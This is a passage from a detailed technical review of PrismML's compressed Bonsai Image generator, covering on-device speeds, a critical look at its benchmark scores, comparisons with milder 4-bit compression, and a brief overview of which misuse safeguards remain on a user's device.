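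That version takes about 22 seconds to generate a 512×512 picture on a recent graphics card. There don't seem to be comparable timings for Bonsai Image in the browser. On Hacker News, jeroenhd reported that the web version crashed the browser, while sroussey got its code working inside another web application and was pleased with it.

### Two minutes on a Galaxy S25+

Duration's Android port shows that small weights don't help much when the software for a chip is immature. The developers tried the 1-bit variant at 512×512 on all three processors in a Samsung Galaxy S25+.

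They started with the CPU, where a modified version of the program stable-diffusion.cpp could already read the packed weights. Each of the four denoising steps took about 2 minutes. The GPU produced a good 256×256 picture of an apple but kept crashing at 512×512.

That left the NPU and the 10.7 GB bundle with expanded weights. With these, a picture took a little over 2 minutes:

| Stage | Processor | Time |
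|---|---|---|
| Encoding the prompt | CPU | 20 s |
| Four denoising steps | NPU | 65 s |
| Decoding the picture | CPU | 45 s |

Using the expanded weights on the NPU was about seven times as fast as using the packed ones on the CPU. The expanded weights took longer to read, but the NPU is so much better at matrix multiplication that this hardly mattered.

Denoising now takes only half the total time. Even if it took no time, the phone would need more than a minute per picture, because the text encoder and the VAE still run on the CPU. According to Duration, a possible next step is to move them to a faster processor.

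Pictures also came out slightly softer on the NPU than on an iPhone. Some numbers in the transformer became too large for the NPU's 16-bit format, so the developers had to run some blocks with lower-precision integers, which Duration suspects caused the softness. The port never became a finished app, and a computer connected by cable has to start each picture.

Duration's earlier port to the iPhone 12 Pro took about 140 seconds per picture, nearly the same as on the Galaxy, although the iPhone is more than four years older. Duration's developers credit Apple's mature software. PrismML's version already ran on Apple's MLX framework, so they could compare their results with it line by line, whereas each family of Android phones has its own chips and tools.

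Both phones slowed down when they made several pictures in a row. This is called thermal throttling. A chip lowers its speed when it gets too hot, and a phone has no fan to cool it. Image generation is particularly prone to this because it keeps the processor busy with arithmetic for seconds or minutes at a time, and smaller weights don't reduce that arithmetic. Draw Things likewise specifies "with adequate cooling" for some of its M5 results.

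PrismML's iPhone times may therefore be too optimistic for someone who makes one picture after another. For the Mac, the company reports a variation of only 0.08 seconds around the 5.78-second average. It gives no such figure for the iPhone, where heat is more likely to affect generation time.

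## How good the images are

Pictures from Ternary Bonsai Image look almost as good as those from FLUX.2 Klein 4B, but fewer of them match the prompt. PrismML's launch post reports that the ternary variant reaches 95% of the base model's accuracy and the 1-bit variant 88%. Each figure is an average over three automatic tests, so it doesn't show where most of the loss is.

The scores below come from PrismML's model card. They include FLUX.1-schnell, an older and much larger four-step model by Black Forest Labs that the launch post omits. The last column shows PrismML's average, recomputed for every model.

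| Model | Year | Transformer | GenEval | HPSv3 | DPG-Bench | Average relative to Klein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 Klein 4B | 2026 | 7.75 GB | 0.819 | 12.84 | 0.853 | 100% |
| Ternary Bonsai Image | 2026 | 1.21 GB | 0.723 | 12.22 | 0.851 | 94.4% |
| 1-bit Bonsai Image | 2026 | 0.93 GB | 0.671 | 11.15 | 0.822 | 88.4% |
| FLUX.1-schnell | 2024 | 23.8 GB | 0.716 | 12.67 | 0.848 | 95.2% |
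| PixArt-Σ XL 2 | 2024 | 1.20 GB | 0.541 | 11.93 | 0.769 | 83.0% |
| SDXL | 2023 | 5.14 GB | 0.300 | 10.05 | 0.740 | 67.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2022 | 1.72 GB | 0.396 | 4.20 | 0.601 | 50.5% |
| BK-SDM-Small | 2023 | 0.98 GB | 0.297 | 3.05 | 0.559 | 41.9% |

### How the three tests work

*GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) tests image generators with 553 short prompts whose results a program can check. The prompts cover six tasks: drawing one object, two different objects, two to four copies of the same object, an object in a certain colour, two objects in a certain arrangement, or two objects that each have a different colour. The generator makes four pictures for every prompt.

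An object detector then finds and outlines the objects in each picture. The program counts the outlines or compares the positions of their centres. To check a colour, it cuts out the object, replaces the background with grey and passes the result to CLIP, a network that matches pictures with descriptions. A picture scores 1 if it matches everything in the prompt and 0 otherwise. The overall score is the average of the six task averages.

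Ghosh and colleagues compared these verdicts with human ones on 1,200 pictures. GenEval's verdicts matched the human ones 83% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 88% of the time. The detector can recognize only 80 kinds of everyday object, has trouble with drawings and can't count the fingers on a hand. Outside the counting task, GenEval doesn't penalize extra objects, so a picture of three books and two laptops passes as "a book and a laptop".

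DPG-Bench tests image generators on 1,065 long prompts, which average 67 words. GPT-4 wrote the prompts and people checked them (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *ELLA*). One example describes an oil painting of a raccoon in a black suit, red bow tie and top hat, with a cane and a garbage bag, in front of misty mountains. GPT-4 also wrote questions for each prompt, such as whether there is a bow tie and whether it is red. Some questions depend on others, so if the bow tie is missing, the question about its colour also counts as failed.

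The generator again makes four pictures per prompt, and mPLUG-large, a model that answers questions about pictures, judges them. The score for a prompt is the share of questions with the right answer. A picture with one mistake in ten therefore still gets 0.9, which makes DPG-Bench more forgiving than GenEval, where a single mistake means 0.

HPSv3 predicts which pictures people would like. Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, collected 1.17 million comparisons in which people saw two pictures for the same prompt and chose the better one, considering beauty, coherence and fit with the prompt. They used these choices to train a vision-language model that gives each picture a score r. The difference between two scores predicts the choice:

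P(first picture preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

When two images have equal scores, HPSv3 predicts a 50% chance that a person will prefer either one. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring image's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. The final version also estimates how uncertain each score is, which pulls the predictions back towards 50%. When Ma and colleagues used HPSv3 to rank eleven image generators, its ranking had a correlation of 0.94 with the human one. On pairs of images from their own dataset, HPSv3 picked the same image as people 77% of the time.

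### What the average hides

PrismML's percentages are the average of three ratios, one per test:

| Test | Ternary / Klein | 1-bit / Klein |
|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 88.3% | 81.9% |
| HPSv3 | 95.2% | 86.8% |
| DPG-Bench | 99.8% | 96.4% |
| Average | 94.4% | 88.4% |

This formula reproduces the percentage in the launch post for every model except the ternary variant, which comes out at 94% instead of 95%. PrismML may have used unrounded scores, which would explain this trivial difference. FLUX.1-schnell, whose transformer is 20 times larger than the ternary variant's, would get a slightly higher 95.2% by the same formula. Oddly, PrismML left FLUX.1-schnell out of the launch post, though a near tie with a 23.8 GB model is one of PrismML's better results.

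The bigger problem is that the average combines a test with hardly any loss and a test with a serious one. On GenEval, the base model fails 18.1% of the time, the ternary variant 27.7% and the 1-bit variant 32.9%. The ternary variant therefore fails about 50% more often than the base model, and the 1-bit variant over 80% more often. Ghosh and colleagues found that overall scores vary by only 0.01 to 0.02 with the random seed, so the seed can't explain the ternary variant's drop of 0.096. PrismML's model card describes the ternary variant as "very close" to the base model on all three tests, which isn't true of GenEval.

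*Mage-Flow* (2026), which introduces a competing image generator, reports GenEval scores of 0.83 for FLUX.2 Klein 4B and 0.87 for FLUX.2 [dev], which has 32 billion weights. Going from 16-bit to ternary weights lowers the score by more than twice the 0.04 gained by going from 4 to 32 billion weights.

PrismML doesn't publish scores for the six GenEval tasks, so it is unclear which ones fell. *Mage-Flow* lists them for the base model, which is nearly perfect with single objects (1.00), good with two objects (0.92), counts (0.88) and single colours (0.86), and much weaker at positions (0.67) and at giving two objects the right colours (0.64). If the ternary variant draws single objects as reliably as the base model, its scores on the other five tasks must have fallen by 0.115 on average. The scores for positions and paired colours are the most likely to have fallen because the base model is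 already weak at both, but this is a guess.

It makes sense that composition would suffer more than appearance, because the early denoising steps determine where objects go, and rounding errors are present from the first step. A later step can still sharpen a badly drawn cup, but it can hardly move it across the table.

Modern models score close together on DPG-Bench, so the ternary variant's near-perfect result is less impressive than it looks. In *Mage-Flow*, the 32B FLUX.2 [dev] leads Klein 4B by only 2.0 points out of 100. The ternary variant's loss of 0.2 points is still small compared with that gap. The 1-bit variant's loss of 3.1 points is larger than the gap, though PrismML's ratio of 96.4% makes it look minor.

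*EPIC* (2026) describes GenEval as largely saturated and reports that its verdicts have become less accurate for modern models. In an audit, GPT-5.5 classified 190 of 227 pictures that GenEval had failed as matching their prompts. Those pictures came from a system designed to fix mistakes in composition, so the share of failed pictures that were wrongly failed is probably much lower for Bonsai Image.

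Some of the failures in PrismML's table must be the detector's mistakes, but that doesn't make the compressed models look much better. If the detector wrongly fails about as many pictures from each model, removing those mistakes lowers the number of failures without changing the gap between the models, so the relative increase in failures would be larger than one half. PrismML used the original GenEval rather than its successor, GenEval 2.

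### Ratios of HPSv3 scores

A ratio of GenEval scores is meaningful because 0 stands for no correct pictures, but the zero point of HPSv3 is arbitrary. Only differences between HPSv3 scores affect the predicted preferences, so adding 10 to every score would change the ratios without changing the predictions. The ternary variant would then have 97.3% of the base model's score, while subtracting 10 would give it 78.2%. PrismML's overall figure would be 95.1% in the first case and 88.7% in the second, instead of 94.4%.

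Scores can be negative. Stable Diffusion 2.0 averaged −0.24 in the tests by Ma and colleagues, so PrismML's method would give it a negative percentage of another model's quality.

The formula above converts score differences into preference rates. The ternary variant scores 0.62 points below the base model, which corresponds to people preferring the original's picture about 65% of the time. The 1-bit variant scores 1.69 points below it, which corresponds to 84%. These figures are rough because they treat the average scores as if they belonged to two single pictures and ignore the uncertainty estimates, but they give a better sense of how the variants compare with the original than "95.2%" and "86.8%" do.

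The 1-bit variant also scores lower on HPSv3 (11.15) than PixArt-Σ (11.93), a 2024 model whose transformer takes up 1.20 GB without any special compression. By the formula, people would prefer PixArt-Σ's picture about 69% of the time. PrismML writes that Bonsai Image substantially outperforms small models with similar memory footprints. This holds for both variants on composition and prompt following, but on appeal the ternary variant is only slightly ahead of PixArt-Σ and the 1-bit variant is behind it.

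HPSv3 scores from different papers aren't comparable. Ma and colleagues measured 8.20 for SDXL and 9.37 for PixArt-Σ, both about two points below PrismML's figures for the same models. PrismML probably used different prompts.

### SDXL at half its native resolution

The most misleading number in PrismML's table is SDXL's GenEval score of 0.300. The table ranks SDXL, released in 2023, below its predecessor, Stable Diffusion 1.5, which scores 0.396. Ghosh and colleagues found the opposite, with 0.55 for SDXL and 0.43 for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

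The likely cause is the picture size. PrismML ran GenEval at 512×512, which it describes as the official protocol. But Ghosh and colleagues prescribed no size and left each model at its default resolution, which for SDXL is 1024×1024. At 512×512, a quarter of the pixels it was built for, SDXL produces cropped or repeated objects, which greatly lowers its score on a test that counts objects. *Generation as Reverse Encoding* (2026) also gives SDXL 0.55, explicitly at 1024×1024.

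PrismML ran the larger models at 1024×1024 for the other two tests. On one of them, DPG-Bench, its SDXL score of 0.740 is in line with the 74.65 out of 100 reported in the paper by Hu and colleagues. With a GenEval score of 0.55, SDXL's average relative to Klein would rise from 67% to 77%, but both Bonsai variants would still beat it on all three tests.

The rest of PrismML's table mostly agrees with other papers. Its scores for the base model, FLUX.2 Klein 4B, are 0.819 on GenEval and 0.853 on DPG-Bench, close to the 0.83 and 85.53 (out of 100) in *Mage-Flow*, which used 1024×1024 images throughout. PrismML's smaller 512×512 images therefore don't seem to hurt the base model's scores, so comparing it with Bonsai Image is fair. PixArt-Σ's GenEval score of 0.541 matches the 0.54 in *Generation as Reverse Encoding*, but its DPG-Bench score is lower in PrismML's table (0.769 against 80.5 out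 of 100), perhaps because of the smaller images.

*Stabilizing, Scaling & Enhancing MeanFlow for Large-scale Diffusion Distillation* (2026) reports a GenEval score of 0.66 for FLUX.1-schnell. PrismML reports 0.716, so it doesn't seem to have underrated that model. The gap between the two laboratories' scores is a good reason not to read much into the ternary variant's lead of 0.007. Nobody outside PrismML seems to have run the three tests on Bonsai Image itself.

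### Text and fine detail in users' tests

None of the three tests is a good measure of small lettering. GenEval's prompts don't call for text, and HPSv3 was trained on pictures shrunk to 448×448 pixels, a size at which small print is hard to read. A model can do very well on GenEval and still be almost unable to render text. For example, Ovis-U1, which has 3.6 billion weights, has the second-highest GenEval score in *Mage-Flow* (0.89) but scores only 0.030 on a test of long English texts.

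The base model is mediocre at rendering text. *Mage-Flow* reports a score of 0.649 for long English texts, compared with about 0.91 for the best four-step models of the same size. The base model's score for Chinese is 0.068. A compressed copy is unlikely to render text better.

This fits what users report. omkamal asked the ternary variant for the word "BONSAI" in large letters with a tree growing out of them, and it spelled the word correctly. An infographic about the four stages of growing a bonsai had the right structure, with numbered stages, but its small labels were gibberish. omkamal blames the base model, but didn't run the same prompt through it, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

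Small letters are difficult partly because the transformer works on patches of 16×16 pixels. A large letter covers dozens of patches, but a small one has to fit into one or two, where a slight numerical error can change its shape. Generating the image at 1024×1024 instead of 512×512 should help, since the same label then covers more patches.

omkamal was happy with most of the other pictures, which included landscapes, portraits, cartoons and pencil sketches. Wide formats held together well, while very tall ones were more likely to need another try with a new seed. PrismML itself advises users to check small text, fine details, object counts and strict compositional requirements for their own purposes, which is a fair list of the weak points.

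Tim Carambat, founder of the local AI app AnythingLLM, reached two different verdicts within days. According to *Local Image Generation Challenges and Quantization Solutions Report* (2026), an AI-written summary of his first video, the ternary variant handled simple prompts well on a MacBook but complex ones badly. Compared with the full-precision model's output on an H100, its images had garbled text, ghosting and wrong details. Carambat doubted that it kept 95% of the original's quality and decided not to build it into AnythingLLM.

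But the build was broken, and Carambat repeated the tests for a second video after PrismML fixed it. This time the ternary variant's environments and objects often rivalled the H100's, according to *PrismML Bonsai Image*, and the 1-bit variant was noticeably worse. Text remained hard for every local model, and even the full-precision one made mistakes. Carambat writes in the video's description that the new results "changed my entire view" of local image generation.

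The second test replaces the first, and complaints about Bonsai Image from its first days may be about the broken build. PrismML ran its benchmarks on an H100, so good scores don't guarantee that the version for Macs and iPhones works properly.

Small tests like these can't establish how much the compression reduces quality. PrismML's GenEval scores imply that about eight in ten pictures from the base model would be correct, compared with about seven in ten from the ternary variant. It takes roughly 150 pictures from each model to clearly distinguish a gap of that size from chance. Someone who tries a dozen prompts could easily conclude that the two are equally good, or that the compressed one is useless.

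A test would be more sensitive if Bonsai Image and the base model used the same prompts and seeds, because both would start from the same noise. Carambat used the same prompts but ran the models in different programs, which can turn the same seed into different noise. PrismML's launch post shows pictures from the two models side by side, but the company chose them. There doesn't seem to be an independent comparison with matched seeds, although anyone with a large graphics card could make one by running the original and the unpacked 1-bit weights in the same program.

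### Newer small models

Apart from the base model, every rival in PrismML's table dates from 2022 to 2024. Small image models have improved a lot since then. The newer models' scores below are from *Mage-Flow*, and the Bonsai scores are PrismML's:

| Model | Weights | Steps | GenEval | DPG-Bench | Long English text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ternary Bonsai Image | 4B | 4 | 0.723 | 0.851 | – |
| 1-bit Bonsai Image | 4B | 4 | 0.671 | 0.822 | – |
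| FLUX.2 Klein 4B | 4B | 4 | 0.83 | 0.855 | 0.649 |
| Lens-Turbo | 3.8B | 4 | 0.83 | 0.871 | 0.909 |
| Mage-Flow-Turbo | 4B | 4 | 0.88 | 0.855 | 0.911 |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 6B | 8 | 0.82 | 0.849 | 0.917 |
| Ovis-U1 | 3.6B | 50 | 0.89 | 0.837 | 0.030 |

Several models of about the same size match or beat FLUX.2 Klein 4B, and three of them are far better at rendering text. (Mage-Flow-Turbo's scores come from its own developers.) But at 16 bits per weight, their transformers take up 7 to 12 GB, too much to replace Bonsai Image on a phone without compression. They are more relevant as possible starting points for compressed models. Lens-Turbo and Mage-Flow-Turbo also make a picture in four steps, and a ternary version of either might render legible labels.

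Other developers shrink image models for phones by using fewer weights rather than fewer bits per weight. *SnapGen++* (2026), from Snap, presents a diffusion transformer with 0.4 billion weights. At 16 bits per weight it would take up about 0.8 GB, less than the 1-bit Bonsai transformer. It makes a picture of roughly 1024×1024 pixels on a phone in 1.8 seconds, while Bonsai Image takes 34 seconds on an iPhone 17 Pro Max. *NanoFLUX* (2026) describes a model with 2.4 billion weights, distilled from the 12-billion-weight FLUX.1-schnell, that takes about 2.5 seconds per picture on a Samsung Galaxy S25 Ultra.

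*DreamLite* (2026) reports an even shorter time, 0.42 seconds for four steps at 1024×1024, on a phone with a Snapdragon 8 Gen 3 chip. That time excludes the VAE and the text encoder. The encoder, which has about 2 billion weights, was so slow on the phone that the developers stored its output for common prompts in advance. Unlike Bonsai Image, DreamLite can also edit pictures.

These three papers came out between January and March 2026, before Bonsai Image, so none of them compares the two approaches. The purpose-built models are clearly faster, because having fewer weights reduces the amount of arithmetic, while storing each weight in fewer bits does not. It is harder to tell whether their pictures are as good as Bonsai Image's.

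The best evidence on their quality comes from *MoI-Bench* (Feng, Rao and colleagues, 2026), a test designed around what people want to do with pictures on their phones. On an iPhone 17 Pro, DreamLite and another small model, Mobile-O, reached the second-highest of four tiers for speed, memory and size. That tier requires a download under 2 GiB, so Bonsai Image is too large for it. But for quality, DreamLite came in the second-lowest tier and Mobile-O in the lowest. Feng and colleagues single out text and the preservation of people's faces as weaknesses of current phone models.

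Bonsai Image doesn't accept image input, so it could score at most 13% on this test, however good its pictures were. That score would put it in the lowest quality tier. Only 150 of the 1,150 tasks are pure text-to-image generation, and a model gets 0 for every task it doesn't support. Feng and colleagues chose this mix because the 1,000 people they surveyed most often wanted to retouch portraits, remove objects, restore old photos and edit text.

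## How much milder compression already achieves

PrismML compares Bonsai Image with the 16-bit original, FLUX.2 Klein 4B, and with older, smaller models. Someone short of memory would try milder compression first, and people were running FLUX.2 Klein 4B at 8, 6 and 4 bits per weight months before PrismML's launch. A 4-bit version takes up roughly a gigabyte more than Bonsai Image and probably makes better images.

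With its scales included, a 4-bit format usually takes about 4.5 bits per weight, as in Bonsai Image's text encoder. At this rate the transformer's 3.88 billion weights take up 2.18 GB. With the text encoder and VAE from Bonsai Image's Apple build, the payload is

2.18 + 2.28 + 0.17 = 4.63 GB

The ternary payload is 16% smaller than the 4-bit version's, and the 1-bit payload is 26% smaller. If the 4-bit version also kept the weights that PrismML leaves at 16 bits, its transformer would grow to about 2.5 GB, and the savings would rise to 21% and 30%. PrismML reports much larger reductions, 4.1-fold and 4.7-fold, because it compares with the original model, but 4-bit weights already achieve a 3.4-fold reduction.

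### Published 4-, 6- and 8-bit versions

The published 4-bit transformers are about as large as this estimate. Hugging Face's page for the Apple version lists 2.35 GB. Disty0's *FLUX.2-klein-4B-SDNQ-4bit-dynamic* lists 2.5 GB for a version that was downloaded 11,389 times in one month in early 2026. The complete download is 5.46 GB, according to Eliovp's *FLUX.2 klein 4B with Paiton on Radeon*. mlboydaisuke's *FLUX.2 klein 4B — Core AI*, another version for Apple chips, has a 2.0 GB transformer and takes up 4.0 GB in total.

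The table adds an 8-bit version from abhishekchohan's *flux2-klein-4b-fp8*, a 6-bit version from skaymakca's *FLUX.2-klein-4B CoreML Conversion* (2026), and a 4-bit version for phone browsers from radames' *FLUX.2 Klein 4B — browser weights*.

| Version | Bits | Transformer | Text encoder | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16 | 7.75 GB | 8.05 GB | 15.97 GB |
| abhishekchohan | 8 | 4.1 GB | 4.4 GB | 8.7 GB |
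| skaymakca | 6 | 2.9 GB | 2.3 GB | 5.4 GB |
| Disty0 | 4 | 2.5 GB | – | 5.5 GB |
| mlboydaisuke | 4 | 2.0 GB | 1.8 GB | 4.0 GB |
| radames (phone) | 4 | 2.3 GB | 0.7 GB | 3.2 GB |
| Ternary Bonsai Image | 1.71 | 1.43 GB | 2.28 GB | 3.88 GB |
| 1-bit Bonsai Image | 1.125 | 0.97 GB | 2.28 GB | 3.42 GB |

Some packagers write "GB" but seem to mean gibibytes, which are 1.07 GB each. The table converts the 8-bit and 6-bit sizes to GB because they match the number of weights only if they are in gibibytes. mlboydaisuke's total may also be in gibibytes, which would make it 4.3 GB.

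mlboydaisuke's version is nearly as small as Ternary Bonsai Image partly because of its text encoder. At 1.8 GB, it's too small to be the complete Qwen3-4B at this precision, so the conversion probably leaves out the encoder's nine unused layers.

radames' phone version is smaller than both variants of Bonsai Image. It replaces the text encoder with one that has only 0.6 billion weights, which saves 1.6 GB compared with PrismML's encoder. Going from radames' 4-bit transformer to PrismML's 1-bit one would save 1.3 GB.

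*The Weight Is Over* (2026) describes how to make such a replacement. A small network with 187 million weights, called the "translator", converts the output of Qwen3-0.6B into the kind of input that the diffusion transformer normally gets from Qwen3-4B. The developers trained only the translator and left the transformer and the VAE unchanged. radames doesn't publish a comparison with the full encoder, so it is unclear how much worse the phone version follows prompts.

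These packagers largely agree with PrismML about which layers to spare. abhishekchohan compressed 100 of the transformer's 109 large matrices and left the modulation layers, the embedders and the output layers at 16 bits. rockerBOO's *flux2-klein-4b-nvfp4-convrot* spares the same kinds of layers, and stores the first and last blocks at 8 bits and the middle ones at 4.

### How 4-bit methods deal with outliers

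Rounding only the weights to 4 bits is fairly easy. Speeding up the arithmetic requires rounding the activations too, which is harder because they contain outliers, a few values many times larger than the rest. Suppose the format has levels from −7 to 7 and the largest activation in a group is 70. The levels must then be 10 apart, and every activation between −5 and 5 becomes 0.

*SVDQuant*, the best-known method for diffusion models, handles this in three steps:

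1. It divides the inputs that contain outliers by some factor and multiplies the matching weights by the same factor. The products stay the same, but the large values are now in the weights.
2. It splits the weight matrix W into a simple part and a remainder, W = L₁ · L₂ + R. L₁ has only a few columns and L₂ only a few rows.
3. It keeps L₁ and L₂ at 16 bits and rounds only R, and the activations that R multiplies, to 4 bits.

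For example, a matrix with the rows (8.1, 4.0) and (4.1, 1.9) is almost exactly the column (2, 1) times the row (4, 2), which gives the rows (8, 4) and (4, 2). Subtracting this product leaves the rows (0.1, 0) and (0.1, −0.1). The largest value is now 0.1 instead of 8.1, so the rounding levels can be 81 times closer together.

The simple part adds little to the size of a large matrix. In *FLUX.2-klein-9B-Nunchaku*, tonera applied the method to the larger Klein model with 32 columns in L₁ and 32 rows in L₂. For a 3,072 × 3,072 matrix, that would add 2 · 32 · 3,072 = 196,608 numbers, or a third of a bit per weight.

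But the extra 16-bit calculation takes time, so later methods try to reduce or avoid it. *Post-Training Quantization via Residual Truncation and Zero Suppression for Diffusion Models* (2025) removes the 16-bit part. *ConvRot* rotates the numbers to spread out the outliers, and rockerBOO used this on FLUX.2 Klein 4B. *LoRaQ* (2026) keeps L₁ and L₂ but rounds them too, and needs no sample data to find them. *Deflating the Hessian* (2026) uses 4 columns and rows instead of 32.

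Yang and colleagues argue that retraining the network makes all of these tricks unnecessary. PrismML probably also used retraining to get its results with far fewer bits, so retraining could produce a very good 4-bit model.

### How much quality the milder versions lose

At 8 bits the loss is hard to see. abhishekchohan generated 16 pairs of images with the original and 8-bit versions, using the same prompt and seed within each pair. The average perceptual difference (LPIPS) was 0.06, where anything below 0.1 counts as nearly lossless. PickScore, which predicts human preferences, was 24.27 for the original and 24.28 for the 8-bit version. The sample is small, but one would expect this result from such mild compression.

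skaymakca had GPT-5.4 grade pictures from the 6-bit version, which averaged 8.35 out of 10 for text prompts, about the same as the online version. The text encoder was more delicate. At 6 bits its output had a correlation of 0.957 with the original's, but at 4 bits only 0.20, which made it useless. PrismML's encoder also has 4 bits per weight and works, so the number of bits isn't the whole story. skaymakca's method replaces each weight with an entry from a small table of shared values, and perhaps too many weights shared each table.

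The evidence at 4 bits comes from the older FLUX.1 models. Yang and colleagues reduced both the weights and activations of FLUX.1-schnell to 4 bits. The model scored 0.675 on GenEval with plain rounding and 0.715 after distillation. PrismML measured 0.716 for the 16-bit model. Scores from different laboratories aren't strictly comparable, but the loss after distillation looks small.

Even 3 bits can work reasonably well. Lee and colleagues report a score of 0.678 for FLUX.1-schnell with 3-bit weights and activations and no retraining. That is about 0.04 below PrismML's 16-bit score, while the ternary variant of Bonsai Image scores 0.096 below its own base model. FLUX.1-dev did worse, scoring 0.584 at 3 bits.

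Nobody seems to have published GenEval scores for a 4-bit FLUX.2 Klein 4B. Judging by these results, a good 4-bit version should lose a few hundredths at most. The ternary variant loses more and is about 0.75 GB smaller, so the 4-bit version is the better choice on any device with room for it.

The milder versions can still edit pictures. skaymakca's version accepts photographs, but it often replaced people's faces when changing a photo's style, and its edits averaged only 5.97 out of 10.

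### Was Bonsai Image the first on an iPhone?

PrismML believes Bonsai Image was the first image model "in its parameter class" to run "directly" on an iPhone. On Hacker News, liuliu replied that this claim was wrong, though worded carefully enough "to be not entirely wrong". liuliu develops Draw Things, an app that runs image generators on Apple devices. According to liuliu, the app already ran FLUX.2 Klein 4B on iPhones with 6-bit or 8-bit weights, generally faster than PrismML's software runs Bonsai Image.

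Draw Things' own records support the first part of this reply. Draw Things' *Downloads* (2026) dates its support for FLUX.2 Klein to 22 January, a week after the model came out and four months before Bonsai Image. The App Store page for Draw Things lists FLUX.2 among the models for iPhone and iPad. In April, Draw Things published sample code for app developers that runs an 8-bit Klein 4B on the user's device (*Releases*, 2026).

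There doesn't seem to be a published timing of Klein on an iPhone, but Draw Things had long been running much larger models there. According to its *iPhone 17 Pro doubles AI performance*, FLUX.1, with 12 billion weights, makes a 768×768 picture in two steps in under 35 seconds. Qwen Image, with 20 billion weights, takes just over 45 seconds. A 4B model should therefore run on the same phone.

So Bonsai Image was not the first 4B image model on an iPhone, or even the first version of FLUX.2 Klein 4B. If "directly" means without compression, as liuliu guesses, Bonsai Image wouldn't qualify either, since PrismML compressed it much more heavily. The claim is probably true if limited to generators of this size with binary or ternary weights.

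The speed claim in liuliu's reply is harder to check. Draw Things took about 10 seconds per step to run FLUX.1 at 768×768. Klein needs a little under half as much arithmetic per step, so it should have taken just under 5 seconds. PrismML's iPhone times are 2.35 seconds per step at 512×512 and 8.5 seconds at 1024×1024, which also suggests just under 5 seconds at 768×768. By this rough estimate, Klein in Draw Things and PrismML's model were about equally fast.

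Draw Things has since become faster, at least on newer Macs. For Apple's M5 chips, it added models that round both the weights and the activations to 8-bit integers. The chip can then do matrix multiplications in 8 bits, which Draw Things measured as 1.61 to 1.87 times as fast as in 16 bits. The company reports that the app is 1.24 to 2.57 times as fast on an M5 Max as the next-best programs, including MFLUX. Draw Things' *Introducing Lightning Draft* (2026) says Klein 4B takes around a second or less on that chip.

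liuliu has an obvious interest in the comparison, and gains on a Mac don't prove gains on a phone. The reply is still plausible, because Bonsai Image does its arithmetic in 16 bits and has no advantage there.

Milder compression also takes less work to apply to a new model. Draw Things took a week to compress FLUX.2 Klein, while PrismML took four months. Draw Things has since added FLUX.3 [klein], which has 5.6 billion weights.

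### Where one or two bits make the difference

Laptops rarely need the extra compression. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 is now on device* (June 2026) announced that new ASUS ProArt laptops would come with Klein 4B installed. The target is to generate a picture in under five seconds with 8 GB of graphics memory while other professional apps are running.

Phones with 8 GB of memory can also manage without Bonsai. skaymakca's 6-bit version peaked at about 3.7 GB on a Mac, the same peak one user reported for Ternary Bonsai Image. skaymakca concluded that it would fit on an iPhone 15 Pro Max, but hadn't yet tried it on a phone. A 4-bit version that unloads its text encoder before generating the image should need only about 3 GB at 512×512. Duration's 1-bit port has the same peak on the iPhone 12 Pro, which has 6 GB, so a 4-bit version might fit on 6 GB phones too.

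On a 4 GB iPhone, a 4-bit transformer alone exceeds the app limit of about 2.1 GB. The 1-bit transformer takes up less than half of that, so with a small text encoder like radames', everything could fit:

0.97 + 0.66 + 0.17 = 1.80 GB

The app could also load the networks one at a time, which would leave more room for working memory. Whether the model runs normally would then depend on using binary weights.

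A 4-bit model could stay within the limit by reading some of its weights from storage as needed. Draw Things has done this with half the weights of several larger models since May 2025. It reports that this halves memory use and slows generation by about 2%, measured on a Mac with 96 GB of memory. The slowdown is small because the chip uses each weight for thousands of image patches before moving to the next one. It could be larger on an old phone with slower storage.

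A small encoder would make PrismML's compression more useful in a browser too. Replacing the 4-bit transformer in radames' phone version with the 1-bit one would reduce the download from 3.2 GB to about 1.9 GB. At 100 megabits per second, the download would take two and a half minutes instead of more than four.

Very low precision matters most for language models that are too large for a phone even at 4 bits. A 27B model takes up about 15 GB at 4.5 bits per weight, while PrismML's 1-bit Bonsai 27B takes up 3.9 GB. The weights need to fit in memory because loading them from storage for every token would be far too slow.

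The case is weaker for large image generators. FLUX.2 [dev], with 32 billion weights, would shrink from 18 GB at 4.5 bits to about 5 GB at 1.25 bits, but each step would still need roughly eight times as much arithmetic as Klein's. Ternary weights also lower Klein's GenEval score by more than FLUX.2 [dev] gains from its size. Unless larger models lose much less quality from this compression, a small generator at 4 bits would follow prompts better than a large one at 1 or 2 bits.

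A model with fewer weights and more bits per weight can also be faster. *SnapGen++* includes a generator with 1.6 billion weights at 4 bits, which should be about 0.9 GB, nearly the same size as the 1-bit Bonsai transformer. It makes a 1024×1024 picture in 6.7 seconds on an iPhone 16 Pro Max, a fifth of the time Bonsai Image needs on the newer iPhone 17 Pro Max.

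## Which safeguards remain on the user's device

The only safeguards certain to reach the user's device with Bonsai Image are those Black Forest Labs trained into FLUX.2 Klein 4B. Nobody seems to have tested how well they survived PrismML's compression. Filters and watermarks can run on a phone or laptop if the software includes them, but account records and bans need a server.

An image service can act against misuse at six points:

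| Safeguard | On a company's server | On the user's device |
|---|---|---|
| Removing harmful pictures from the training data | Yes | Yes, the model never learned from them |
| Training the model not to draw certain things | Yes | Yes, but compression or further training can weaken it |
| Checking the prompt | The company checks every prompt | Only if the app has a filter |
| Checking the finished picture | The company checks before delivery | Only if the app has a filter |
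| Marking the picture as AI-generated | The company adds the mark | Only if the app adds it |
| Keeping account records | The company can limit, ban or report users | No |

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* describes how the checks work on a server. Classifiers first examine the request and refuse it if it violates the company's policy. A separate model, trained to reason about content policies, then examines the text, any uploaded pictures and the generated picture. According to the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, the successor keeps the same basic system and adds safeguards for new risks.

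OpenAI can change these checks for all its users at once. An app developer could run similar checks on a phone, but they would take up memory, and users who don't install updates would keep the old ones.

### What Black Forest Labs did before release

Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [klein] 4B Base*, the card for the undistilled model, describes safety measures for the whole Klein family. The company removed several categories of sexual pictures from the training data. It also worked with the Internet Watch Foundation, a nonprofit that combats online abuse, to remove known child abuse images.

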